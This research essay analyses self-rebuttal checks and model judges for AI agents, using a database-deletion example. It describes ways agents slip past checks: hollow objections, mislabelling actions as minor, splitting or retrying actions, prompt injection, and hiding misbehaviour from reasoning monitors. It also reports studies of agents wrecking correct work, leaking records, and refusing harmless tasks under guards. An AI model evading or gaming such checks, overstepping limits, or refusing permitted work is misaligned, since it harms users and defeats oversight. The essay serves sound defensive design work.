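*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) shows why it is hard to build a filter that would improve these numbers by letting the agent change its mind only when it should. In the experiments, a model answered a multiple-choice question, saw how several other models had supposedly answered, always differently from it, and then answered again. In one case, a small Qwen model correctly said that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three others chose the reverse, and it switched to their answer.

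Changing an answer does harm if the first answer was right, and helps if the first was wrong and the new one is right. A filter that blocked only the harmful changes would have to identify which first answers were right. But a model that could identify them would have had no reason to change them. The filter can therefore be no better than the model's ability to judge whether its own answers are correct.

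Hu measures that knowledge with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a model gives each of its answers a confidence score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six families of models, the best available signal had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. The signals included the models' stated confidence, the probabilities they gave to their answers, and their internal activity.

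The models' written reasons did not help identify which changed answers were harmful. Hu trained a simple word-counting classifier on the explanations a Qwen model gave for 452 changed answers, 333 of them harmful, and it scored 0.46, no better than chance. This is a bad sign for any judge that relies on an agent's explanations, although a careful reader might notice differences that word counts miss.

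Suppose that a designer accepts a check that wrongly flags 10% of good plans, and that these scores follow bell curves of equal width for good and harmful plans.

| AUROC | Harmful plans stopped | Harmful share of plans that pass | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 13% | 4.8% | 14B + 148c |
| 0.64 (bottom of Hu's range) | 22% | 4.4% | 8.7B + 91c |
| 0.77 (the invented example) | 40% | 3.4% | 4.75B + 50c |
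| 0.89 (top of Hu's range) | 67% | 1.9% | 2.8B + 30c |

Groups of models had the same weakness. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, groups ended with the right answer 71% to 100% of the time when they started mostly right, but at most 32% of the time when they started mostly wrong. Going from 6 models to 24 did not help, and the majority usually outvoted a correct minority. In Hu's simulation, a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent this.

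These results come from open-weight models, most of them small, under peer pressure that contained no arguments. Applying them to actions is an inference, but it seems reasonable because an agent that withdraws a plan after an objection makes a mistake exactly when the plan was good. Hu expects the limit to hold unless the system gets new information from outside, such as a search result or a test. An agent that searches the scheduled jobs for invoices_old gets such information, so the limit applies to the agent's arguments but not to that search.

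In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of an agent. They asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the chance that a copy of the same model would succeed, or had succeeded, at 100 programming tasks. The estimates made before and after the work had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.64. On average, Gemini gave its finished work a 77% chance of being right, but the true rate was 22%.

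Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing model to look for bugs, as a critic would, before giving its estimate. This lowered confidence in all three models. GPT's confidence fell by 11 percentage points on successful work and 12 on failed work, so looking for bugs didn't help it tell the two apart. Scaling down its original estimates would have had the same effect. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on successful work and 16 on failed work, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failed work are encouraging, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

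### Money and time

Checks are usually cheap. JevAct added little to the cost of running an agent. *AgentGuard* (2026), which tests a guard for coding agents, reports that an average run cost 16.2 cents with the guard and 15.8 without. A critic that investigates costs more. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, a review that looked for bugs cost 52 cents, against 23 for an ordinary one, because the model took nearly twice as many steps. If c is 52 cents, the 50c in the break-even formula is $26.

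The delay is also small for most office work. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) puts each round of reflection at half a second to two seconds. Loading a large web page can take longer, so a reflection that prevents one pointless search may save time overall.

Delay matters more when the situation keeps changing. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with moving objects when the simulated world paused while it thought, and 17 when the world kept moving. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses Tetris to explain how an agent should handle this, since a player can compare options while a piece is high above the stack but must decide quickly once it gets close. Some checks are also slow in themselves. One robot safety system in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) made harmless tasks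 take about 20 times as long.

The longest delay usually comes from waiting for a person. An agent that works overnight and stops at 2 a.m. to ask about invoices_old may do nothing until morning. In Claude Code, a false alarm normally leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries something else. But if nobody is there to ask, repeated blocks end the session. The loss from a false alarm, B, can therefore be a few seconds or a whole night's work for the same command.

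### More thinking and worse results

Thinking for longer can improve a decision, but only up to a point. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), letting Claude Haiku 5.5 reason before deciding when to stop a task cut its average loss relative to the best possible decision by 79%, ignoring time. Setting it to reason harder brought no detectable improvement but raised the 99th-percentile response time from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

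Agents can also reason about things they could simply test. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,018 runs by coding agents and scored how far each agent relied on its own reasoning when it should have been trying things and reading the results. Agents with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. Some kept planning without acting, and others gave up because they predicted failure without testing the prediction. Harder tasks may cause both long reasoning and failure, so the correlation doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the failures. The models studied are also old by now.

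Results for newer models are more mixed. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents computer tasks in which other agents supplied false or outdated information. More reasoning helped five of ten models and made little difference to four. It hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in loops and ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 13.8% to 20.8% between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, while its cost rose 46%. Claude Opus 5 cost 42% more at the highest setting and improved by less than two percentage points, which could be chance.

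Extra reasoning also does little to help an agent recognize when to do nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly changed nothing in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference too small to be significant. Telling the agent it could change nothing helped more. A self-rebuttal check should likewise list "do nothing" and "ask the engineer" as possible outcomes, so that the agent doesn't treat every objection as an obstacle to the deletion.

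### Caution that does harm

Checks often make agents refuse harmless work. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), every defence tested made agents refuse far more harmless requests, and those refusals explained much of the fall in performance. The tests on robots showed the same link: the agent completed 61.9% of harmless tasks without a guard, but 45.2% with a guard that raised false alarms on 26.8% of them. False alarms were more common when the guards read the agent's detailed plan, perhaps because verbs such as "cut" look more dangerous out of context. A self-rebuttal check also works from a detailed plan, so it may have the same problem.

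This loss is avoidable. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports a check on each tool call that gave false alarms 2.2% of the time and left the share of completed tasks unchanged at about 71%. But the check was fairly weak, reducing unsafe calls only from 10.6% to 7.7%.

What the agent does after a block matters as much as the block. If it cannot delete invoices_old, for example, it should still clear the temporary files. The reviewers in *AgentGuard* counted 129 runs in which the guard prevented a harmful action, and in 100 of those the agent still finished all the harmless work. In 55 runs, the agent abandoned harmless work it could have done.

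An objection can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. In *"You're Right, Let Me Fix It"*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents finish a task correctly or take over correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could not check the accusation. In one case, the accusation was that a security certificate had caused a fault on a website. The agent found that there was no replacement certificate and recognised that removing the existing one would cut off secure access to the site, but removed it anyway. Of 14 recent models, the worst performer damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding the evidence in its favour.

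The accusations came from outside the agents' own reasoning in most tasks, so objections that an agent writes for itself may have less force. But the study shows a harm that the break-even formula omits because it assumes that a stopped plan leaves everything as it was. An agent that accepts a bad objection may go on to "fix" something that was working.

Doing nothing can also be the more dangerous choice. Suppose an agent discovers that a company's password has leaked and plans to cancel it. Cancelling it is hard to undo and will lock out some employees, so there is good reason to run the check. But every minute of argument gives a thief more time to use the password. Here B may be larger than H, and the designer should let the agent act first and explain afterwards.

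### Choosing when to check

A company can start the check according to whether an action is reversible, how much is at stake, or how unsure the agent is. Each of these estimates a different part of the break-even formula. If p is the chance that a plan is harmful, s the share of harmful plans that the check stops, and f the share of good plans it stops, then a check on that plan pays when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × f × B + c

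The agent's uncertainty is an estimate of p. The stakes determine H. If an action can be undone, H is at most what it takes to undo it plus any damage done in the meantime.

Reversibility is a practical first filter for deciding which actions to check, because few actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, of which Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Checking only those would mean 8 checks per 1,000 calls. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share may be higher in fields such as finance.

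*Magentic-UI* (2025) shows how a developer can apply the distinction. The system labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, while scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button may or may not be irreversible, so a model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

Fixed labels are weak because reversibility depends on the circumstances. Deleting a table is reversible if the backup works, and the agent may only be assuming that it does. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early mistake can also prevent later remedies. If the agent deletes the old backups to free space and then deletes invoices_old, the first deletion makes the second permanent.

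**Stakes** cover the cases that reversibility misses. An agent can correct a wrong price on a shop's website in seconds, but by then the shop may have sold at a loss all night. Anthropic graded past sessions on a scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. An agent that uses such a scale before acting may repeat its original mistake. If it believes that nobody uses invoices_old, it will give the deletion a low score. It is safer to judge stakes by facts that software can read, such as whether the server is live, how many people will receive a message, or how much money a payment involves.

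**Uncertainty** is the least reliable of the three. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so agents have some sense of when a task may be beyond them, but the company adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more. A check that started only when an agent had doubts would have skipped most of those failures, and it would also skip invoices_old if the agent were 95% sure that nobody used it. Predicting when a second look will help is hard even for a program trained to do it. When Zhang chose between keeping every answer, revising every answer and revising selectively, the chosen policy still did worse than no revision in 10 of 82 combinations of model and test.

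An agent's confidence is a poor reason to skip a check, so the company's software can start one for every irreversible or high-stakes action, whatever the agent believes. The agent can request a check for any other action, and its doubts are a good reason to run one.

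## How an agent can pass the check without real scrutiny

Even if software starts a check before every irreversible action, the agent may complete the check without seriously considering whether to act. This can happen unintentionally because of how language models write and judge text. It can also happen when training rewards the agent for passing, or when the agent has an aim that its user doesn't share.

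### Objections that are easy to answer

An agent that writes both sides of an argument may raise only objections it already knows how to answer. Before deleting invoices_old, it might warn that the deletion could slow the server, reply that it will run the command at night, and record a pass. This can happen even if the agent isn't hiding anything. People often write about server load when they discuss deletions, so that objection comes easily to a model trained on their writing.

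*First Try Matters* (2025) offers indirect evidence from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. It examined what these models do after they reach a first candidate answer. Most of their later reflections confirmed that answer, and in most cases less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. This is partly because many first answers were already right. But the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so a long list of objections may not mean that the agent found the decision difficult.

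A separate critic helps because it does not have to answer its own objections. But if it shares the agent's blind spot, even a sincere, thorough critique can miss the auditors, unless the critic can read records that the agent has not seen.

### Reasons written after the decision

The agent may also have settled on the action before it writes any objections. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early decisions in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model read a request and a list of tools, then decided whether to use a tool. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before the model began to reason. The classifier predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on two sets of requests.

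That could just mean that most of the requests were easy. The researchers therefore altered the models' internal activity to push them towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. An unrelated alteration of similar size reversed none.

The models often invented reasons for the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. After the push towards using tools, it noticed the same problem but concluded that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. On one test, two other models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which Qwen had switched to using a tool. They classified 53 as mainly inventing facts or intentions and 5 as dismissing a known obstacle. An agent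 already inclined to delete invoices_old could dismiss the limits of its log in the same way.

Other experiments find gaps between written reasoning and what drives a choice. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models had demonstrably used a hint, they mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models typically settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, and that the remaining steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping once the model had settled shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

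Written reasoning is not always for show. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mostly required recall, the researchers could read the final answer from a model's internal activity long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the text and the internal answer developed more closely together, especially in DeepSeek-R1. The models backtracked or reconsidered almost exclusively in responses where their internal confidence also shifted a lot. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that can abstain from acting. Its decision was barely predictable three quarters of the way through the reasoning (AUROC of at most 0.68) and almost fully predictable at the end (0.976).

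An agent is therefore most likely to write objections without real scrutiny when a decision seems easy to it. Deleting invoices_old seems easy because the table has "old" in its name and nobody appears in the log. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide to what models will do, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

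A judge can avoid part of this problem by checking facts instead of the agent's sincerity. If software has searched the scheduled jobs for invoices_old, the result is useful even if the agent had already made up its mind. A person still has to answer objections that no record can settle, such as that the engineer might mind losing old invoices.

### Judges that favour their own work

Model judges tend to score their own text higher than other text, a bias called self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues traced it in 2024 to judges giving higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, as their own text is. If the agent and the judge are the same model, the judge may score a weak answer about invoices_old too highly. The bias varies widely in size. In *UDA* (2025), judges on one set of questions ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%, relative to other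 judges.

Using a different model as the judge should reduce self-preference, but models also tend to favour the output of related models, so a company would need to test the pair of agent and judge it plans to use.

A second bias depends on which conversation the judge reads the action in. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate actions such as code changes and emails. The models rated the same action both in a fresh conversation and in the one where they had taken it, either in the same response or in answer to a follow-up question.

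| Where the model rated its own code | AUROC for telling working code from faulty code |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 |
| Same response | 0.89 |

The models overrated their own code mainly when it was faulty, and faulty code is what a check needs to stop. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation presented the code as its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Large shifts toward higher risk ratings were five to ten times rarer.

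Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias, but using a fresh conversation mostly removed it, so this is one of the easiest ways to improve a self-rebuttal check. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after hours of work. They also found that stating who wrote the code barely changed the ratings, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias judges in both directions. The safest option is to show the judge the action without naming its author.

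### When training rewards a pass

The failures described so far can occur in an agent that hasn't been trained on the check, but training can make them worse. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. At first, a pass is some evidence that a plan is safe. If the developer then rewards passes, training strengthens whatever produces them, which can be safer plans, weaker objections or more persuasive answers. The pass rate can therefore rise without the plans becoming safer. Both the model in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and the solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to win a judge's approval for wrong solutions.

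A model can learn to make excuses even if nobody rewards the excuses, so it may not be enough to stop rewarding agents for passing the check. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained copies of the small model Llama 3 8B to prefer a particular kind of choice, such as a smaller reward now over a larger one later. The training did not directly reward or punish the content of the reasoning. The researchers then gave each model written principles that required the opposite choice, and asked it to say what it thought the right response was, go through the principles one by one, and then answer.

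As models were trained towards a particular preference, they followed the principles they were meant to follow less often and increasingly twisted them to fit that preference. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours. One model, trained to comply with harmful requests, argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to fight racism. A self-rebuttal check puts an agent in a similar position, because the agent also starts with a plan and then has to test it.

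The excuses also misled the judge model, the original Llama 3 8B, which the researchers used to decide whether each response followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it correctly spotted a violation when given only the final answer but approved the same answer when given the reasoning too. A stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. One excuse that misled the stronger judge came from a model that had to choose the greatest long-term benefit. The model took the immediate reward and wrote of the later one, "I may not even need it in a year." An agent could make the same argument about a table that the finance department uses once a year.

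The models complied more often on average when they were asked to follow the principles directly, without first stating their own preference, though compliance still fell during training in most settings. This suggests that the critic should see the engineer's request before the agent's plan. The experiment used one small model, trained entirely on examples that conflicted with the later principles. A company would be unlikely to train a model that way on purpose.

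Punishing bad reasoning is risky too. Howe and Carroll cite earlier work at OpenAI in which models penalised for what they wrote in their reasoning learned to hide the problem and kept misbehaving. Developers can also grade reasoning by accident during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a case in which OpenAI found that it had done this and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. The reviewer found the evidence largely reassuring.

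An indirect reward for passing is even harder to remove. Suppose a developer rewards an agent only for finishing tasks, but runs the self-rebuttal check during training. The agent must pass the check to finish any task that needs a consequential action, so the developer is still rewarding passes. Leaving the check out of training avoids this, but the agent gets no practice in writing good objections. The developer could instead train a separate critic and reward it for finding real mistakes.

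### Avoiding or repeating the check

An agent can also avoid the check altogether. If it decides which actions are consequential enough to need the check, it can classify a deletion as minor. An agent rewarded for speed has a reason to classify actions as minor, even if it never plans to escape scrutiny. Software can trigger the check instead, but only for dangers its programmers anticipated. These risks follow from the design of the check, not from experimental results.

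Splitting an action into small steps can have the same effect. An agent might delete invoices_old one year at a time because small deletions put less load on the server. If the check applies only to actions above a certain size, it may never run, even though the steps together delete the whole table. Software can add up the effects on each table, account or recipient and start a check when the total is large. It will sometimes group unrelated steps and raise false alarms, and it may miss connected steps that different agents take.

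Retries weaken a check because its mistakes add up. If a check stops a share *s* of harmful plans and the agent may try *k* times, and if each verdict is independent, then

share of harmful plans stopped = *s*^*k*

The invented check in the earlier example stopped 40% of harmful plans. If the agent had three tries at each plan and needed only one approval, the check would stop only 6.4% of them, so about 47 of the 50 harmful plans would pass. It would also stop almost none of the good plans, and 4.7% of the plans that passed would be harmful, compared with 5% before any check. Real verdicts on the same plan are not independent, so retries would weaken the check less than this, but a judge that varies from one run to the next is still vulnerable to them.

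The company can log every attempt and show the judge the earlier refusals, so that the judge can require a changed plan or a new fact before considering the action again. For example, the agent could try again if finance confirmed that nobody needs the table, but not if it had only improved the wording of its argument. The log has little value if nobody reads it, and the judge may still mistake a trivial change for a new plan.

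### Excuses for not acting and text from outsiders

The check can also give an agent a way to avoid work, because an agent that stops at an objection appears careful. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. Qwen3-4B normally ran the search at once. After the researchers pushed it away from using tools, its reasoning raised the missing state as a problem and ran almost three times as long, and it asked the user for more information instead of searching. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues asked models to criticise their own biased answers, the models often refused to answer at all. Neither result shows that a model wanted to avoid work.

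A company can detect needless stops by including some harmless tasks whose right answer it knows and counting how often the agent stops. It should be careful about punishing those stops in training, because the agent may also learn to keep quiet about real dangers.

Outsiders can supply false objections or false answers through prompt injection, which means planting text in a file, email or web page that the agent will read as an instruction. In their test of insecure code, Khullar and colleagues injected comments that seemed to come from the project's maintainers, kept the cases in which a model followed them, and then asked the model to review its own work. The model's bias towards its own work made it more likely to approve code that an outsider had influenced.

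In the database example, a planted note saying that finance had approved the deletion could defeat the objection about yearly use, and a false note about a court case could block a safe deletion. The judge should treat such text as a claim to verify, and should accept permission only from someone authorized to give it. This is difficult because a genuine warning from finance may also reach the agent as a note or an email. A judge that ignored all outside text would miss these warnings, which are the information a good check needs most.

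### Testing the check with known mistakes

A company can test whether its check has become a formality by planting plans it knows are harmful and counting how many pass. UK AISI used a related method for a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. Its researchers tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified to estimate how often it missed one. They still treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds, since it may miss kinds of cheating that the examples don't include.

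A company can also overestimate a self-rebuttal check by testing it only on ready-made examples instead of the agent's own mistakes. When Khullar and colleagues had a model rate code it had not written, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that implied the code was its own, well above its AUROC for code it had written.

It is better to let the agent make the mistake itself. The company could set up a copy of the database in which a yearly job reads invoices_old, ask the agent to free some space, and keep the runs in which it plans to delete the table. The company could then count how often the agent still plans to delete the table after arguing against doing so. This takes more work than writing a list of bad commands, and an agent that recognises an artificial task may behave better than it would in real use.

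### Careless agents and agents with aims of their own

Whether the check helps depends on why the agent was about to do harm. A careless agent has overlooked something and would change its plan if it noticed. Writing an objection may remind it that the log covers only 90 days, and it has no reason to hide that from the judge. In this case the check serves the agent's own goals, even if the agent sometimes writes weak objections.

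An agent with an aim of its own may already know the objection and consider the harm acceptable. It learns nothing from writing the objection down, and it can use its reasoning skill to write a convincing answer. The small models that Howe and Carroll trained behaved somewhat like this, although nothing suggests that the models set out to deceive anyone.

It can be hard to tell an agent that forgot about a risk from one that gives the risk too little weight. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic situations where nobody had asked for anything harmful, and found that risky actions were common. In one scenario, an AI system summarises patient records for a hospital that is overwhelmed with emergencies. The risky action is to send the records to an outside service that would process them faster. An agent that had forgotten about confidentiality might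 write one objection and decide not to send them. An agent that valued speed more than privacy could write the same objection, answer that lives were at stake, and send the records.

Safety instructions and guardrails had unstable or limited effects in those tests. Neither is a self-rebuttal check, but the result gives little reason to expect that another written requirement would restrain an agent whose priorities are wrong. A fixed rule that blocks uploads of patient records to outside services would better protect the hospital from such an agent.

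## How to judge the quality of an objection and its answer

Every self-rebuttal check depends on someone correctly judging whether an objection has failed. Philosophers and computer scientists have theories of how objections and answers relate, and other researchers have tried to measure which criticisms are useful.

### Objections to a conclusion and to its evidence

*Defeasible Reasoning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, describes two kinds of defeater for reasoning that is sensible but can turn out to be wrong. A rebutting defeater is a reason against the conclusion. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has good reason to think that all swans are white. A single black swan rebuts that conclusion, although the earlier sightings remain true. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose a bird expert says that not all swans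 are white, and a reliable friend then says that the expert is incompetent. The expert's word is no longer good evidence, even though the expert may be right.

In the database case, the agent infers from its 90-day log that nobody uses invoices_old. The objection "a yearly job reads this table" rebuts that conclusion, while "a 90-day log cannot show yearly use" undercuts the argument for it. The second objection removes the agent's reason for thinking that nobody uses the table, without giving any reason to think that somebody does.

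A rebutting objection and the conclusion it denies count against each other. Pollock thinks that if two reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, a listener with no other information should believe neither. An agent in that position should not delete anything. The agent's original argument does not count against an undercutting objection in the same way, so the agent cannot defeat the objection by citing the log again.

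The agent could still find separate support for its plan, such as written confirmation from the finance department that nobody needs the table. The log would be just as short, but that would no longer matter, because on Pollock's account a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. A judge should therefore count an objection as failed when it no longer affects the decision, even if it is still true.

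### Who decides what counts as a defeat

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a mathematical account of how exchanges of objections and answers end. It starts from a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, and ignores their content. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if, for every argument that attacks it, some argument in *S* attacks that attacker. A sceptical reasoner first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then adds those that the accepted arguments defend, and continues until no more can be added.

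Suppose an agent plans to delete invoices_old because nobody uses it, and the objection is that the log is too short to show this. The agent answers that it has searched every scheduled job and none of them reads the table. The objection attacks the plan, and the answer attacks the objection. Nothing attacks the answer, so the reasoner accepts it, and also accepts the plan it defends. Argument theorists say that the answer has reinstated the plan.

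Now suppose the agent answers instead that a table still in use would have a more current name. If the judge records this as an attack on the objection, the pattern of attacks is the same as before, and the theory approves the deletion again. The outcome depends entirely on what the judge records:

| The judge's decision | Accepted arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer defeats the objection | Answer and plan | Delete the table |
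| The answer does not affect the objection | Answer and objection | Keep the table |
| The answer and the objection defeat each other | None | Keep the table |

In the last case, Dung's theory also allows a more permissive reasoner to accept either side, including the argument for deleting the table. A designer who lets the agent act when the judge is undecided has chosen this more permissive kind of reasoning.

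A judge needs some way to tell a good reply from a bad one, because an agent can always write another reply. Dung bases the theory on an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", which fairly describes many arguments but would be a dangerous rule for such an agent.

### Criteria for objections and answers

A useful objection meets four conditions. It is specific to the proposed action, so an objection to one deletion, for example, would not apply equally to every deletion. It would change the decision if it were true. Someone other than the critic can check it. And the plan has not already dealt with it.

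Researchers who grade criticism use similar standards. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) measures whether reviews of scientific papers suggest concrete steps and tie their judgements to the text, partly because a third party can verify both. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a critic of a flawed plan gets full marks only for naming the right step and the right kind of flaw, giving a reason that supports this diagnosis, and proposing a minimal repair that adds no new flaw. Generic advice to rewrite the plan does not qualify. Unlike these graders, someone judging a real plan doesn't already know where the flaw is, so the four conditions can only identify objections that are worth checking.

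A good answer to an objection either brings evidence from outside the argument or changes the plan. If an agent plans to delete a database table, a search of the scheduled jobs counts as outside evidence, and so does a successful test of the backup. A remark about what table names usually mean doesn't count, because the agent could have written it without looking at anything. The exception is when the critic has misread the plan, for instance by objecting to the deletion of a different table. The agent then only has to point to the exact command.

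Consider three objections to deleting invoices_old:

- **Generic:** "Deletion is permanent, and somebody may need these data."
- **Specific but wrong:** "The refund program looks up old invoices in this table and will fail the next time a customer returns something."
- **Decisive:** "The log covers only 90 days, and a yearly accounting job may read this table. Search the scheduled jobs."

Here are their scores on an invented scale from 0 to 2:

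| Condition | Generic | Specific but wrong | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to this action | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Would change the decision if true | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Can be checked | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Not already considered | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| What a check finds | Nothing definite to check | The program reads another table | A yearly job reads the table |

An objection that turns out to be wrong rightly scores as high as one that turns out to be decisive, because nobody can tell which is which before checking. The agent can fully answer the objection about the refund program by opening the program's settings and finding that it uses another table. But when the agent searches the scheduled jobs, it finds that the yearly report does use the table. The agent can't argue this objection away, so it has to change the plan, perhaps by leaving the table alone and deleting temporary files instead.

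The judge should require an objection to meet all four conditions, rather than add up the scores and set a pass mark. A warning that deletion will slow the server for four minutes is specific, new and easy to check, so it could pass on its total score even though it would not change the decision.

A company can test whether its judge applies these conditions by making good objections worse in one respect at a time. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) does this with human criticisms of video captions, creating separate versions that are less accurate, less complete or less constructive. If the judge scores the decisive objection just as highly after the company removes the sentence about scheduled jobs, its scores don't reflect whether an objection can be checked.

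### Ratings and biased judges

The simplest way to measure quality is to have people or models rate it, as the faculty panel rated the risks that premortem teams found. Model judges are cheaper, but irrelevant features can sway them. Self-preference is one of several such biases.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether judges still picked the better of two answers after a change that should not matter. The judges were seven language models and eight typed decision models. Like JevAct's judge, typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as an angry or fearful one, lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. Several of these models also sided with an answer when told that most people preferred it.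 If a critic warned about the yearly report in an alarmed tone, such a judge might prefer a calm but worthless answer.

Newer language models are less biased in some respects. In that experiment, the 2026 models hardly ever changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, whereas all eight typed decision models changed theirs. But in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap.

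The evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no bias towards longer answers in 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Llama and two other models preferred padded answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The studies used different tests, so a company has to test its own judge. The company can swap the order of the texts, pad one of them, and repeat the same request, because a judge may grade the same text differently on another run. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a model graded the same plans three times, and the success rate it reported for one type of task varied by 12 percentage points.

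These biases make persuasiveness a poor measure of quality. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 model judges were swayed by persuasive language in solutions to maths problems, and often scored wrong solutions higher because of it. A company that rewarded persuasiveness would therefore teach critics to stop good plans and agents to get bad ones approved.

A better test is whether the judge's decision depends on the objection being true. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) compares true and false claims about the same operation in a piece of code, which separates the effect of a claim being true from the effect of it being made at all. A company could do the same with two copies of its database, only one of which has a yearly job that reads invoices_old. In both cases, the judge would see the objection that a yearly job reads the table, and could look at the jobs. If it stopped the deletion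 equally often in both, the objection would have persuaded it without making it check anything.

### Finding flaws without inventing them

Researchers can also give a critic plans or products with known flaws and count how many it finds. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model looked for planted flaws in programs that predict medical outcomes, using only the programs' replies to its queries. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each program always agreed, so there were only 24 independent cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

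A high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured both kinds of error by giving 12 models 114 pairs of modules from chip designs. The two modules in each pair had the same specification, but one worked and the other had a bug. The models saw one module at a time and could not run it. These are five of the results:

| Reviewer | Misses | False alarms | Both modules judged correctly |
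|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% |

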